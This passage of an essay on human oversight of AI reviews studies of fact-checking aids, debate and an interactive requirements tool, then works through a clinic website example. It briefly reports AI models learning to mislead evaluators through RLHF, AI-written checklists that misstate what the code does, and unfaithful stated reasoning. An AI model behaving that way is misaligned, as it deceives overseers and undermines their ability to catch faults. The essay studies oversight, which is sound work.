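| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

People who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning followed the AI whether it was right or wrong, so its mistakes cancelled out much of the benefit. Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The AI can reach a wrong verdict by misreading good sources, and a person who sees only the sources may read them correctly.

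With quotations and a majority vote, the combined accuracy of people and AI rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of this increase may have come from practice, because the ratings without help were from an earlier round. By a later round, participants' unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced it. The best display for overseers may therefore change as they gain experience.

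These participants could look up the facts, and they were already better than the AI on the sentences they judged. Recchia's participants could also search the web, but finding a passage about contract law is easier than knowing how it applies to a case.

Jain and colleagues also tried a simple form of debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. It neither helped people nor misled them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for human judges. The title's contrast between humans and weaker AI models is a reason for caution about experiments that use AI models in place of people.

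### A tree of small choices

One such experiment concerns people who want an AI to build a website but cannot specify everything it needs. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, designed a program that divides the project into small decisions:

1. The person writes a short request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform".
2. An AI model divides the project into a tree. The five main branches include core functions, business rules and user experience, and each has smaller topics below it.
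3. For each small topic, the person chooses or ranks a few options. They can also answer that they don't care or don't know.
4. The program summarises the person's preferences and revises the rest of the tree to fit them.
5. After the last topic, a model writes a requirements document, which describes in detail what the website must do.

For example, one user picked easy access to internal systems as a priority for a university website. In the document, this became a requirement for a single login that works across several systems, a feature the user did not need to know existed.

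To test the program, Zhou and colleagues had language models write requirements documents for real websites. They then measured how many of those requirements the program could recover from a short request and the user's choices:

score = requirements met / all requirements

The table shows the average scores on 37 websites:

| Model that wrote the document | No dialogue | Free-form dialogue | Tree of choices |
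|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline result is that the tree improved Gemini's score by 54% over free-form dialogue, from 0.359 to 0.554. But free-form dialogue with Gemini worked worse than no dialogue. Compared with no dialogue, the tree improved Gemini's score by 19% and Claude's by only about 4%. The benefit was clearer in a test of finished websites, where an AI judge gave average scores of 0.656 with the tree and 0.338 without dialogue.

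In the main tests, a language model played the user. It received the full target document and instructions to behave like a non-expert. When human annotators answered some of the same questions, the simulated user agreed with them 68% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time. The simulated user therefore chose options much as people do when they have the document. But a real customer doesn't have this document, and may not have thought about most of the requirements in it.

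Zhou and colleagues also hired one non-expert, who worked through ten cases with GPT-5 from requirements the researchers supplied. The scores rose as the person answered more questions. The test did not compare the tree with free-form dialogue, so it cannot show that the tree helped this person more.

One of the ten cases was a tool for monitoring website speed. The target document called for a web page, an interface for other software and a tool that technicians could run by typing commands. Of these, the program's document included only the web page. People have little reason to reject a recommendation when they don't know what they are missing, and in one exchange the user accepted the recommended option for two of three questions.

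Letting users answer "don't know" is sensible, because the program then does not have to treat a guess as a preference. But each "don't know" leaves the decision to the model. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the program could build on an early misunderstanding, and they do not intend it for safety-critical uses.

This task differs from Recchia's because customers are the best judges of what they want from a website, so the program only has to help them express it. The tree helps them do that. Customers are less able to judge whether the finished code is secure, and the paper leaves the supervision of code to future work.

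### Four conditions and a clinic's website

Corrections to classifiers tended to succeed under four conditions:

- The person could see the error.
- The fault had a familiar name.
- The display was faithful, meaning that it showed what the model really used.
- Someone could check the effect of the edit.

Suppose an AI writes the code for a clinic's website, and a manager who can't program has to approve it. Each patient's records have a web address that ends in a number. The code checks that visitors have logged in, but not that the records belong to them, so patients can read each other's records by changing the number.

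A sparrow in front of a lake is plainly not a waterbird, and Clarify sorted the model's mistakes into a separate column. But the clinic's website looks normal to everyone who logs in and reads their own records. The manager would not notice the missing check in the code either, and people often overlook faults they have no reason to suspect, even with an explanation in front of them. Training on human approval, the usual way of training chatbots, can make errors harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that this training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators without making its answers more accurate.

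The manager might not know the programmers' term, "missing authorisation check", but would immediately understand "patients can open each other's records". An expert or another AI could therefore describe the fault in words the manager can act on. This works less well when the manager understands the consequences but not the cause. If two people edit a record at the same moment and one change disappears, the manager can report the lost change but probably cannot say what the code should do differently.

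A checklist written by the AI can mislead the overseer. It might include "access control: yes" when the login page has access control but the records don't. The AI may also have written the list without properly checking the code. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes the general danger: if a model's stated reasoning is unfaithful, a supervisor who reads it doesn't learn how the model actually reached its answer. With code, an expert or a testing program can compare the checklist with what will actually run. A neural network's internal activity is harder to check because even specialists struggle to read it reliably.

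Once the AI has changed the code, the manager can check the edit by logging in as one patient and trying to open another patient's records. This takes no programming skill, but the manager has to know that the test is worth doing. A successful test on one page does not show that the other pages are safe. Software can test thousands of pages, but someone still has to decide what it should test for. By contrast, researchers correcting bird classifiers could measure accuracy on labelled pictures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports finding no literature on how to scale up human oversight to large amounts of AI-written code.

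The manager can meet some of these conditions with help, but much of that help has to come from someone or something that understands the code.

### Splitting a hard judgement into easy ones

The sparrow study is the most encouraging precedent, because participants could recognise a striped chest without knowing the species. Some of the manager's work could be similar. "Can one patient open another patient's records?" is much easier to answer than "Is this code secure?" If security specialists wrote a good list of such questions, managers at many clinics could use it to catch serious faults without learning to program, and the specialists would not have to inspect every website.

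The non-experts still depend on expert knowledge, however, because the list contains it. In the sparrow study, researchers chose features that distinguish the two species. A strict sandwiching experiment would not allow the non-experts to use such a list, because experts wrote it. This dependence on experts may not matter for a clinic's website, since security specialists could write the list, but it matters a great deal for a task that no human expert understands, because an AI would have to write the list.

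That went wrong in Recchia's second study, where experts judged most of GPT-4's suggestions unhelpful. Recchia and colleagues also built software that divided each answer into separate facts, checked them by web search and reached a verdict. It was no more accurate than asking a model the question. Newer models could probably write better lists, but a non-expert would still find it hard to tell whether an important question was missing.

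Understanding a concept can also require expertise. In English and American contract law, a promise is usually binding only if it has "consideration", which means that the other side gives something in return. A non-lawyer would probably misread the term. Rewriting it as "Does each side give something in return?" prevents that, but answering the question can still take legal knowledge, for example when someone promises only to do what they already had to do.

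Small judgements also have to be reliable. Suppose a conclusion depends on six separate judgements, and a person gets each one right 90% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all six are right is:

0.9⁶ = 53%

With ten judgements, it falls to 35%. A classifier that adds up weighted concepts can often tolerate a mistake because the other concepts may outweigh it, but a website may not, since one missing check can expose every patient's records.

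Some faults come from how the parts of a task fit together. One part of a program might record a drug dose in milligrams while another reads the same number as micrograms. Each part could pass its own checks. A person who correctly answered every question about each part on its own would still approve a dangerous program unless someone thought to ask whether both parts use the same unit.

None of these human studies let participants correct the concepts inside a model, so they test concept-level feedback only indirectly. A direct test would give non-experts an editable list of concepts, not chosen by experts, for a task they cannot judge. It would also need a comparison group that saw only the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with a modern frontier model in which human judges using an oversight technique had outperformed judges who saw only the answer.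 The closest result comes from Jain and colleagues, whose participants judged uncertain sentences more accurately when shown quotations than when shown the AI's verdict and confidence.
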